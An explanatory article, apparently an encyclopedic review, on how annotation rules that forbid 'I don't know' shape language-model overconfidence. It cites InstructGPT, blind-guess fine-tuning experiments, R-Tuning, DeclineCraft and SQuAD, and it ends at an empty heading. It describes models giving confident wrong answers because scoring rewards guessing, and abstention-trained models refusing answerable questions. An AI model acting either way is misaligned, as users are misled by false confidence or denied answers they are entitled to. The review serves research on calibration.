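# How annotation guidelines that forbid abstention shape model overconfidence

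## How a labeling rule reaches a model

Annotation guidelines are the written instructions that AI developers and researchers give to annotators (also called labelers, raters or crowdworkers), the people who write, label or rate data for their models. Some guidelines leave annotators no way to say "I don't know" because they require an answer to every question, a winner in every comparison or a minimum length for every reply. A model trained on the resulting data may learn to answer in a confident tone whether or not it has the knowledge. Such a model is overconfident, meaning that the confidence it expresses, in wording or in a stated probability, exceeds its accuracy. It is hard to establish whether a guideline causes overconfidence in a particular model, because several steps lie between the instructions and the model's replies, and other influences enter at each step.

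### The path from instructions to behavior

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge but does not make it a good assistant. Annotators help with the training that follows. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes in full what they did for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, wrote detailed instructions for each task, and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

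The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, the requests that users type. About 13,000 prompts went into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. SFT raises the probability of whatever the annotator wrote, whether or not the model had any basis for that answer. If every example answers the question, the training data contains no examples of declining.

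Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own replies to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four replies yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score. For each pair, training minimizes

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the reply the annotator preferred, r_l is the score of the other, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between the scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the first reply. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The formula has a place for a winner and a loser and none for "I could not tell". InstructGPT's rating interface in fact encouraged ties between replies of similar quality, but the team dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model.

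The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes replies to further prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the replies, and training shifts the model toward high-scoring replies. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its SFT version. This step needs no new human labels, so anything the reward model learned from the rankings, including any preference for a confident tone, also affects replies that no annotator has read.

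Developers still work this way, with far more people. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who work from instruction guides. They read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarize the request, and then rate and critique candidate replies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited later the same month in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

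Researchers have measured the steps from labeling rule to model separately. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the step from guideline to data in 14 English datasets for testing language understanding. The guidelines for these datasets showed crowdworkers a handful of example questions. On average, about 73% of a guideline's examples shared one wording pattern, and about 61% of the items that crowdworkers then wrote repeated it. In QUOREF, a reading-comprehension dataset, roughly 36% of the guideline's examples opened with "What is the name", as did 59% of the collected questions. In a comparison of instructions with and without examples for two datasets, the pattern was much rarer without examples, which is good evidence that the guideline caused it.

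The pattern also affected the models. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions from seven of the datasets that followed the guideline's pattern. The smaller models averaged 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on questions without it, a drop of about a quarter, while the larger models lost about 8%. When the training data included both kinds of question, the smaller models' gap shrank to about 7%, so most of the original gap came from the narrow training data, not from harder questions. These results concern how people phrase questions, and an outright ban on "I don't know" may work differently from an example that crowdworkers half-consciously copy.

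*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how written answers affect behavior, using four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) of one to seven billion parameters. The researchers made two versions of the SFT data, keeping every question but replacing the answers in 2.5% of the examples. The new answers declined to answer, in varied wording, in the first version and encouraged answering in the second. The researchers retrained each model on each version from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, and counted how often it declined questions that have no known answer. All four models declined more often with the first version and less often with the second.

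Luo and colleagues chose the 2.5% using influence functions, which estimate how strongly each training example pushes a given behavior. One chosen example was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original answer compared them anyway. Rewriting the same number of random examples had a weaker effect, and deleting the chosen examples or counting them double had no consistent effect. The result makes it plausible that a rule could matter even if it changes only a small share of the answers people write. But a guideline applies to whatever examples happen to come up, not to ones selected for their influence, and the replacement answers here came from researchers' templates, not from annotators following a rule.

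The evidence for comparisons comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the unseen labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labelers whose rankings they had trained on. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a new labeler's choices almost as well as another labeler would have. They would presumably also learn a preference that labelers had taken from a guideline. Few tests vary only the guideline and measure the effect on the finished model, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that the effect of different instruction sets needed more study.

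### Four kinds of rule

Rules that leave no room for "I don't know" come in four kinds. The examples in the table are illustrations, not quotations.

| Kind of rule | Example | What goes missing from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory answer | "Write an answer to every question." | Questions whose honest answer is "I don't know" |
| Forced choice | "Choose the better reply, A or B." | Pairs that the annotator could not separate |
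| Length or detail target | "Write at least four sentences." | Short replies, including a short admission of ignorance |
| No-skip or no-refusal | "Rate every task, whatever the subject." / "The reply must not decline the question." | Any sign that the annotator lacked the knowledge to judge / replies that decline |

A no-skip rule requires annotators to rate every item, while a no-refusal rule forbids answers that say "I don't know". Under a no-skip rule, the replies being rated may still hedge or decline, and an annotator can give full marks to one that admits ignorance. The ratings become less reliable, however, because an annotator who cannot check a claim has to judge it by something else, such as how fluent or confident it sounds. A no-refusal rule applies even when the annotator knows that nobody has the answer, so abstention either disappears from the data or remains only as an example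 of a bad reply.

Forced choice restricts the annotator, a length target restricts the answer, and a mandatory-answer rule restricts both when the annotator writes the answer. InstructGPT's labelers had more freedom than these rules allow, because OpenAI generally told them to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise.

### Abstention, hallucination and calibration

Abstention means declining to answer, or to judge, because one does not know. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research, uses the word more broadly for any refusal to answer a query, including refusals over possible harm. The narrower sense is more useful for studying overconfidence. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may know the answer, and a guideline can encourage such refusals while forbidding admissions of ignorance.

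*AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that models ought not to answer directly, uses a second language model to classify each reply. "I don't know" and "I am not sure" count as abstention, and so does pointing out what is wrong with the question. A direct answer without sufficient caveats does not count. Hedged replies are harder to classify because they signal uncertainty, with wording such as "I think", while still giving an answer. Researchers may count a heavily hedged reply as an abstention in one study and as an answer in another, so abstention rates from different studies are not always comparable.

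A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Hallucination and overconfidence often occur together, but they are separate faults. If the birthday is in autumn, the answer "I think it is 3 July, but I'm not sure" is false but expresses little confidence.

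Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the common comparison to a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

Suppose a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence in each and gets six right. A calibrated model would get about nine right, so this one is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Ten answers is a small sample, but a model that really was right 90% of the time would get six or fewer right in only about one in eighty such sets. If the model's confidence had been 60%, the same ten answers would have been perfectly calibrated, with no gain in knowledge. Abstaining on three of the four questions it got wrong would also have helped, because six of the remaining seven answers would have been right, or 86%, which is close to its 90% confidence.

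A model's confidence can appear in probabilities or in wording. The probabilities are those it assigns to possible answers, or a percentage it writes when asked for one. The wording is whether it states an answer flatly or puts "I think" in front of it. In the October version of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells models to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for numbers, and to use phrases such as "I believe" or "I'm not sure" instead. A model can have calibrated probabilities and overconfident prose, for example if it assigns a probability of 60% to answers that are right 60% of the time but states them as plain fact. Annotators see only the prose, so their guidelines are more likely to affect the wording first.

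Much of the best-known evidence concerns the probabilities models assign to their answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model could answer only A, B, C or D. The pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Later stages of training can therefore damage calibration, but the charts don't show which part of those stages was responsible. Labeling rules are one of several possible causes.

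### When guessing pays

RLHF and most tests of language models attach scores to answers, and a little algebra shows when a scoring scheme rewards guessing. Let a right answer earn a, let a wrong one cost b, and let abstaining earn c. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns on average

p·a − (1 − p)·b

while abstaining earns c for certain. Guessing pays when the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying out gives p·a − b + p·b > c, and therefore p(a + b) > b + c. As long as a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, a + b is positive, and dividing by it gives the break-even rule:

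p > (b + c) / (a + b)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining scores zero, the confidence threshold for answering is 1/2. If a wrong answer loses nine points instead, the threshold rises to 9/10. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers, with the other scores unchanged, which puts the threshold at t.

If abstention scores the same as an error, then c = −b, and the numerator, and therefore the threshold, is zero. Guessing then beats abstaining if it has any chance of being right, and ties with it otherwise. An exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank works this way, and Kalai and colleagues argue that most popular tests of language models do too. The Model Spec instead ranks "no answer" below right answers and above wrong ones. This places c between −b and a, so the threshold is between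 0 and 1, but the ranking alone does not determine its exact value.

With human raters, the threshold also depends on whether they notice that an answer is wrong. Suppose right answers get an average score of 1 and abstentions 0.5. If raters catch every error and give wrong answers 0, then b = 0 and the threshold is 0.5. If they miss many errors and wrong answers average 0.6, then b = −0.6 and the threshold is (−0.6 + 0.5) / (1 − 0.6) = −0.25. A threshold below zero means that guessing always scores higher on average than abstaining. A no-skip rule can produce this result without telling raters to punish "I don't know", because it requires them to rate answers they cannot check.

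The formula describes what a scoring scheme rewards, but a model may not fully learn the highest-scoring behavior during training. The formula also doesn't directly apply to SFT, where the model imitates examples and receives no score, so a guideline affects the model through what those examples contain.

### What to ask of each case

Developers cannot count on a model to follow even carefully written rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with the company's written rules, and lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among the aspects of behavior that often require different techniques. Annotators also stray from their instructions. Contractors told Cox that people had been fired for having AI do their work. Using AI this way could introduce another model's habits into the data. One person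 who had worked on models for several companies admitted to choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

Finding a guideline that forbids abstention and a model that is overconfident is therefore not enough to show that one caused the other. Each case also requires knowing what the rule said and whom it bound. The data must show the rule's effect, either in missing abstentions or in ratings that favor confident-sounding replies, and there must be a measured change in the model. Even then, the change might have come from pretraining, raters' own preference for confident prose, the developer's later processing of the data, or the developer's efforts to score well on certain tests.

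## Experiments that change only the label on unknown questions

A direct causal test of a mandatory-answer rule would train copies of one model on the same questions and change only the labels on questions the model cannot answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) came closest to this experiment in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They assigned the labels themselves instead of having annotators follow a guideline, so they tested the kind of data such a rule would produce, not the rule itself.

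### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues call a question unfamiliar when answering it requires knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. Suppose a training example asks who founded a certain company. If the founder's name appeared in the pretraining data, the model already has some link between the name and the company, and fine-tuning only has to bring that link out. Without the link, the model would have to memorize the name from scratch, which is slow. It can reduce the loss (the error that training minimizes) more easily by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and hypothesize that the model resorts to it whenever a user asks something unfamiliar.

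In symbols, the blind guess is

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, s_i is the label on example i (or the reward rule, in reinforcement learning), and L is the loss. P is a single probability distribution over answers. It does not depend on the question, so the same P has to serve for every unfamiliar example.

In SFT, the loss on an example with label y is −log P(y). If a model predicts the same distribution P for every question, and a fraction q(y) of the labels are y, its average loss is −Σ q(y) log P(y), which is smallest when P matches the label frequencies q. Suppose half the unfamiliar multiple-choice examples are labeled B and half are labeled C. A model that spreads its probability evenly over A, B, C and D has an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. A model that ignores the question and puts half its probability on B and half on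 C has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

If every unfamiliar example has the label "I don't know", always giving that reply to unfamiliar questions brings the loss on them to zero. If the labels are true answers, they are thousands of different names, places and dates. The best blind guess then spreads over names, places and dates, and a model that draws from it will state one of them, usually a wrong one. (A real model can presumably still use the form of the question, and give a person's name when asked "who".)

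### Three ways to label the same questions

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. They had the pretrained model answer each question 12 times and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the labels, keeping all other training details the same.

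| Version | Familiar training questions | Unfamiliar training questions | Replies as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | True answer | True answer | More and more wrong answers |
| Matched "I don't know" | True answer | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
| Scattered "I don't know" | Mostly true answers, some "I don't know" | The same mixture | No change in how often the model abstained |

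The all-answers data contained no mistakes. An annotator who was required to answer every question, and who looked up each answer and copied it correctly, would have produced the same labels, and the model would still have learned to make up answers.

The scattered version had as many "I don't know" labels as the matched version, but placed them without regard to whether the model knew the answer. Training on such data can teach a model how often to abstain, but not on which questions. Only the matched labels made the model's abstentions depend on whether it knew the answer.

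If a developer simply lifted a ban on "I don't know", annotators would presumably write it when they didn't know the answer themselves, even though the model might know it. If the gaps in their knowledge overlapped only loosely with the model's, the data would look more like the scattered version than the matched one.

A second experiment used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In one training set, the labels were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for all questions. In the other, only the familiar questions had evenly spread labels, and the unfamiliar ones were labeled half B and half C. Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C. Difficulty does not make B or C more likely to be correct, so this pattern must have come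 from the labels. That makes this test the more convincing of the two, although nobody would write a guideline requiring such labels.

### Rewards in place of labels

Kang and colleagues found the same fallback when they trained with reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining lost 3 points in one run and scored 0 in the other. With a = 2 and b = 3, the break-even formula, p > (b + c) / (a + b), gives a threshold for answering of (3 − 3)/5 = 0 in the first run, where c = −3, and 3/5 = 0.6 in the second, where c = 0.

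A model that picks one of four options at random is right a quarter of the time and earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. This is better than the −3 for abstaining in the first run but worse than the 0 for abstaining in the second. As questions became less familiar, the models in the first run increasingly guessed and those in the second increasingly abstained. Before the reward training on TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues had trained the model to say "I don't know" 40% of the time, so the first reward rule led to guessing even in a model that had already learned to abstain.

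Getting the incentive right does not always work so well. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-14B 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds τ. They stated this threshold in the prompt and varied it. Across twelve reinforcement learning runs, each on 504 questions, neither tying the reward to the stated threshold nor the other training changes they compared produced consistent gains. Unlike Kang and colleagues, they had not first fine-tuned the model to abstain. This may explain part of the difference, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model already produces. But the prompt did offer abstention as an option, and the two studies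 also used different models and training budgets.

Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. Compared with a simpler confidence filter, the selector raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second question set, NQ-Open, it scored worse than a system that always abstains.

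Reward models also guess blindly on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct (1) or incorrect (0). The familiar training examples were half correct and half incorrect. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the model's scores for unfamiliar test answers drifted toward 1, whether or not those answers were right. When all the unfamiliar training examples were incorrect, the scores drifted toward 0. A reward model trained only on correct unfamiliar examples would reward a chatbot for making confident claims about obscure subjects.

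A reward model can overrate answers to unfamiliar questions even if every rating it learns from is accurate. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained two reward models for long answers on ratings from the same automated fact-checker. One learned from texts by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model with knowledge that Llama 2 7B lacked. The other learned from Llama 2 7B's own texts, which tended to be wrong where that model lacked knowledge. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts greatly overrated unfamiliar answers. When it was used for reinforcement learning, 53% of the claims in Llama 2 7B's short biographies were true, compared with 64% with the other reward model and 47% after supervised fine-tuning alone. For film and book plots, the figures were 54%, 80% and 45%.

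Human raters who look up facts could create the same problem by giving high marks to correct claims that the reward model can't check. Raters who can't check the claims themselves and give high marks to whatever sounds confident would probably make it worse.

### New facts and lost facts

Training a model to state answers it hasn't learned might also damage the knowledge it already has. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, with questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database. They sampled 170 answers to each question and classed a fact as unknown only if none was correct. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data while keeping its size fixed.

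The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when performance on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had barely learned them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on test questions was lower. A simple linear equation fitted the results closely:

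accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

When the training data contained only unknown facts, accuracy also fell on facts the model had been sure of before fine-tuning, from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a dataset that was half known and half unknown. At the early stopping point, the model trained on the original labels answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the new labels answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. With longer training, the first model's accuracy fell to 38.8%. The second model's accuracy on the questions it answered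 stayed at 61.8%, though it answered slightly fewer. Gekhman and colleagues ran these experiments on a single base model.

They interpreted the damage as a learned habit of giving ungrounded answers, which fits the blind-guess account. A follow-up that shares an author with the original study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), points to a different cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect in smaller open-weight models, where accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. They then taught a model the countries of invented places, some with names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others with random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

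Training on invented places lowered accuracy on real places much more when the invented places had realistic names than when they had identifiers. With 10,000 invented places, accuracy fell 10.3 points with realistic names and 2.1 with identifiers. With a million, it fell 39 points with realistic names, while identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. Both kinds of example train the model to answer questions about things it has not seen in training, so they should have been about equally harmful if the habit of answering caused the damage. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar-looking things. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model toward putting Milan in Greece.

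The finding weakens Gekhman and colleagues' results as evidence about labeling rules. Even their "I don't know" experiment fits either explanation, since relabeling a question also removes the new fact that could interfere with old ones. The finding does much less to weaken Kang and colleagues' case, because they measured replies to questions the model could not answer, while Kaplan and colleagues measured only the loss of facts the model had known. Both mechanisms could operate in the same model, and they need different fixes. Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss from 15 points to about 2 without changing any labels, by penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, but that method does not teach a model to say "I don't know".

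### The cost of teaching "I don't know"

A developer who wants matched labels has to decide how little a model must know before the label changes. Gekhman and colleagues changed the label only if the model failed 170 times out of 170. Kang and colleagues changed it if the model got the question right fewer than six times in 12, which is close to a break-even threshold of 1/2. Their cut-off trains the model to abstain even on a question it gets right five times in 12.

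Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used the quickest check of what a model knows, a single attempt at each training question. They argued that training only on correct answers teaches a model to guess. Their main method keeps the true answer in every example, rather than replacing it, and adds "I am sure" if the model's attempt was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. An annotator could follow a rule like this and still answer every question.

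*R-Tuning* was tested on three models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. One measure was average precision, which is high when the answers a model is most confident in are also the most likely to be right. On MMLU subjects seen in training, the largest model scored 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning and 68.9 with the added phrases. But on one set of unseen subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model did better with ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 78.1 compared with 74.6. The method also improved average precision on a question set left out of training, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues took as a sign that models learn declining to answer as a general skill. Luo and colleagues are less optimistic, and cite earlier work in which abstention learned from instruction data carried over poorly to other domains and models.

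More recent tests show how much accuracy models can lose when "I don't know" replaces the answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, compared models fine-tuned to abstain with the models they came from. Trust-Align 3B got 22.7% of the answerable questions right, against 49.1% for its predecessor, and the larger Trust-Align 7B got 24.5%, against 57.9%. The smaller model abstained on 395 answerable questions, 43.2% of which its predecessor had answered correctly, so the training lost about 170 right answers. The fine-tuned models abstained more often when they should, but attempted fewer questions that had answers. *DeclineCraft* describes this as a shift along the trade-off between the two, not an improvement in the trade-off itself. Abstention training can also fail in the opposite direction and leave a model that still hallucinates,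 according to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026).

Part of the problem may be that "I don't know" is the only alternative to an unqualified answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, tested this with models that answer questions about videos. Their annotators labeled a question answerable if the video showed the answer, guessable if visible clues narrowed it down, and unanswerable if nothing in the video helped. If only the neck of an instrument is in view, for example, the instrument is guessable because its strings suggest a guitar, a bass or a ukulele.

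The study fine-tuned each model twice on the same 546 questions. "Refusal-aware" training used "Cannot be determined from the video" as the label for both guessable and unanswerable questions. "Guess-aware" training relabeled only the 147 guessable questions, as "Probably X, because C", where C is the clue. The table shows the share of test questions that each version refused when the prompt allowed an answer, a hedged guess or a refusal.

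| Model | Training | Answerable, refused | Guessable, refused | Unanswerable, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | None added | 0.6% | 11.4% | 40.9% |
| | Refusal-aware | 10.7% | 84.6% | 97.1% |
| | Guess-aware | 7.1% | 47.1% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None added | 2.7% | 50.3% | 86.7% |
| | Refusal-aware | 15.7% | 91.6% | 99.2% |
| | Guess-aware | 2.1% | 30.8% | 87.3% |

With refusal-aware training, the models learned to refuse as labeled, but they also refused questions that the video plainly answered. With guess-aware labels, the smaller model refused 47.1% of guessable questions, down from 84.6%, and kept nearly all of its refusals of unanswerable questions. The larger model gave a suitable hedged guess on 40.4% of guessable questions, up from 1.4%. However, it also began to hedge on some answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.3% to 84.4%.

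The two training sets differ as two annotation guidelines might, since one permits only an answer or a refusal and the other also permits a hedged guess. Changing 147 labels produced very different models. The instruction in the prompt had far less effect. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues also put three worked examples, one of them a hedged guess, in the prompt of the untrained 8B model, suitable guesses rose only to 9.3%.

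### Where a model chooses between answering and abstaining

If training data can shift a model from abstaining to guessing, the model must contain something that settles the choice. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for it in ten open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. Nguyen and colleagues divided the tokens into a set A that opens an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure", and a set C that contains everything else, and defined a margin:

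Δ = (highest score in C) − (highest score in A)

A positive margin means that the model leans toward answering. Its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, it was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time. But it was zero or above on 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models were set to answer these despite having some signal that they were unanswerable.

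Nguyen and colleagues then used adjustable gates to weaken or preserve each component of a model and find which ones moved the margin. Typically about 5% did. Those that push toward answering tend to sit in earlier layers, and their effects add up as the model processes the question. Those that push toward abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the lean toward answering. Amplifying the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated mistaken abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components even a thousandfold did not eliminate mistaken answers. A small classifier that used the activity of these components was 12.2 points more accurate than the models' own margins, and it reduced the rate of mistaken abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%.

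Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied the same choice using pairs of questions that differ in one phrase. One question in a pair might ask about a real novel and the other about an invented one. They averaged the difference in a model's internal activity between the two kinds of question to get a direction, r. As the model replied, they added r, multiplied by a number m, to its activity at one layer. In Qwen3-4B, a positive m at certain middle layers made the model abstain more, including on questions it should have answered, and a negative m made it abstain less.

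Itai and colleagues computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. Adding the direction for one also changed abstention on the others, which suggests that the three share a component. Training that makes a model admit ignorance more or less often might therefore also change how often it refuses harmful requests, though they did not test this.

Neither study shows that labels created these mechanisms. Nguyen and colleagues examined only instruction-tuned models, and neither team compared a model before and after training on data without abstentions. We would expect the late, weak push toward abstaining if models rarely see "I don't know" in training, but pretraining could also have produced it.

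### From researchers' labels to a workforce

The fine-tuning experiments are small by the standards of commercial models. The models whose sizes are public have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and most of the answers are a letter, a name or a short phrase. Short answers are easy to relabel because "I don't know" can replace the whole reply. To relabel a biography, an annotator would have to remove only the facts the model doesn't know. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning for long answers partly because such labels would be expensive to collect. They also note that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

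A larger difference is that the researchers chose labels using information that paid annotators usually lack. In the experiments on factual knowledge, they first questioned the model, up to 170 times per question, and used the results to decide which labels to change. Even if annotators had such a record, their labels would suit only the model that produced it, because a later model may know more. A guideline that says "write 'I don't know' if you don't know" bases the label on the annotator's knowledge instead of the model's.

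The video study is different because annotators can see when evidence is missing from the video. They followed written rules for the three levels, and two of them agreed on 57 of the 60 questions they labeled independently. A rule that permits abstention is much easier to apply when the annotator and the model are given the same material.

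## SQuAD: reading questions that always had an answer

In reading comprehension, which means answering questions about a passage, annotators and models also see the same material. Yet one of the most widely used datasets for this task, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), originally had no unanswerable questions. For this first edition, which researchers usually call SQuAD 1.1, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer to every question is a span, a stretch of text from the paragraph.

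### Questions written to fit an answer

Crowdworkers saw one paragraph at a time and had about four minutes to write up to five questions about it. The instructions described three or four questions as "worse" than five. For each question, workers had to "highlight the smallest segment of the paragraph that answers the question". Rajpurkar and colleagues encouraged workers to ask hard questions in their own words, and disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph.

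Workers had to highlight each answer in the paragraph, so they could not use a question that the paragraph didn't answer. This rule filtered out all such questions without making anyone guess.

A second group of crowdworkers answered the questions in the development and test sets, which researchers use to tune and score models. These workers could leave a question blank if no span answered it, and at least one of them did so for 2.6% of the questions. But none of the 87,599 training questions were labeled unanswerable.

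A model trained on such data only has to find the best span. It typically gives each candidate span i a score s_i and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The probabilities of the candidate spans always add up to 1. If a paragraph has three candidates with scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a probability of 79%. If all three fit the question much worse and score −3, −5 and −5, the first still gets 79%, because only the differences between the scores matter. The probabilities therefore can't show that all the spans are bad.

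A fourth option, "no answer", with a fixed score of 0 would change this. Its probability would be about 10% in the first case and 94% in the second. But the option would help only if "no answer" were correct for some of the training questions. In SQuAD 1.1 it never is, so training would teach the model to avoid it.

### Adding questions without answers

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 unanswerable questions to make SQuAD 2.0. This time they told crowdworkers that each question "must be impossible to answer based on the paragraph alone". Each question also had to concern the same people, places or things as the paragraph, and workers had to highlight a phrase that looked like a plausible answer. Without these two requirements, a model could have spotted the new questions by their unrelated vocabulary, or because the paragraph contained no name or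 date of the right type.

The workers' instructions included an example whose paragraph quotes the United Nations Development Programme's description of decentralization as "a way of life and a state of mind".

- **Answerable:** What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme? The quoted description is the answer.
- **Unanswerable:** What is decentralization according to the local government? The paragraph mentions local government but gives no definition from it. The plausible wrong answer is the same quoted description.

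A model that looks only for a definition of decentralization will choose the same span for both questions. To get the second one right, it also has to take into account whose definition the question is about. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of the new questions by hand and found that 93 were unanswerable.

SQuAD scores models by F1, which measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the reference answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the model gave). The scoring ignores articles such as "a", so if the reference is "within a cloud" and the model answers "cloud", precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. On the unanswerable questions added in SQuAD 2.0, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0.

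| System | F1 on SQuAD 1.1 | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| DocumentQA | 81.0 | 62.3 |
| DocumentQA with ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| Humans | 91.2 | 89.5 |

The models' scores fell on SQuAD 2.0 even though Rajpurkar and colleagues had retrained each architecture on the new data, which included 43,498 unanswerable training questions. The fall shows that recognizing a missing answer was hard even for models trained to do it, so it doesn't measure the harm done by SQuAD 1.1. A model that could only pick spans would have scored zero on the unanswerable questions, which made up nearly half of the test. Even if it had kept its F1 of 85.8 on the answerable questions, its overall score would have been about 44, below the 48.9 that a program would have scored by always abstaining.

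The retrained models estimated a probability for each span and the probability that the question had no answer. They abstained when the no-answer probability exceeded a threshold, which Rajpurkar and colleagues tuned on the development set.

The scoring rule implies where that threshold should be. Let u be the probability that the question is unanswerable, and f the F1 that the model can expect from its best span if an answer exists. Answering earns (1 − u)·f on average and abstaining earns u, so answering pays when

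u < f / (1 + f)

Suppose a model expects to score 0.8 on a SQuAD 2.0 question if the passage contains an answer. To maximize its overall expected score, it should answer when it puts the probability that there is no answer below 0.44. If it expects to score only 0.2, it should still answer when that probability is below 0.17. A model that is sure the passage contains an answer, but has little idea which span it is, therefore does best by guessing. SQuAD 2.0 rewards a model for recognizing that a passage lacks an answer, which is narrower than rewarding it for admitting that it doesn't know.

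### When annotators could mark "no answer"

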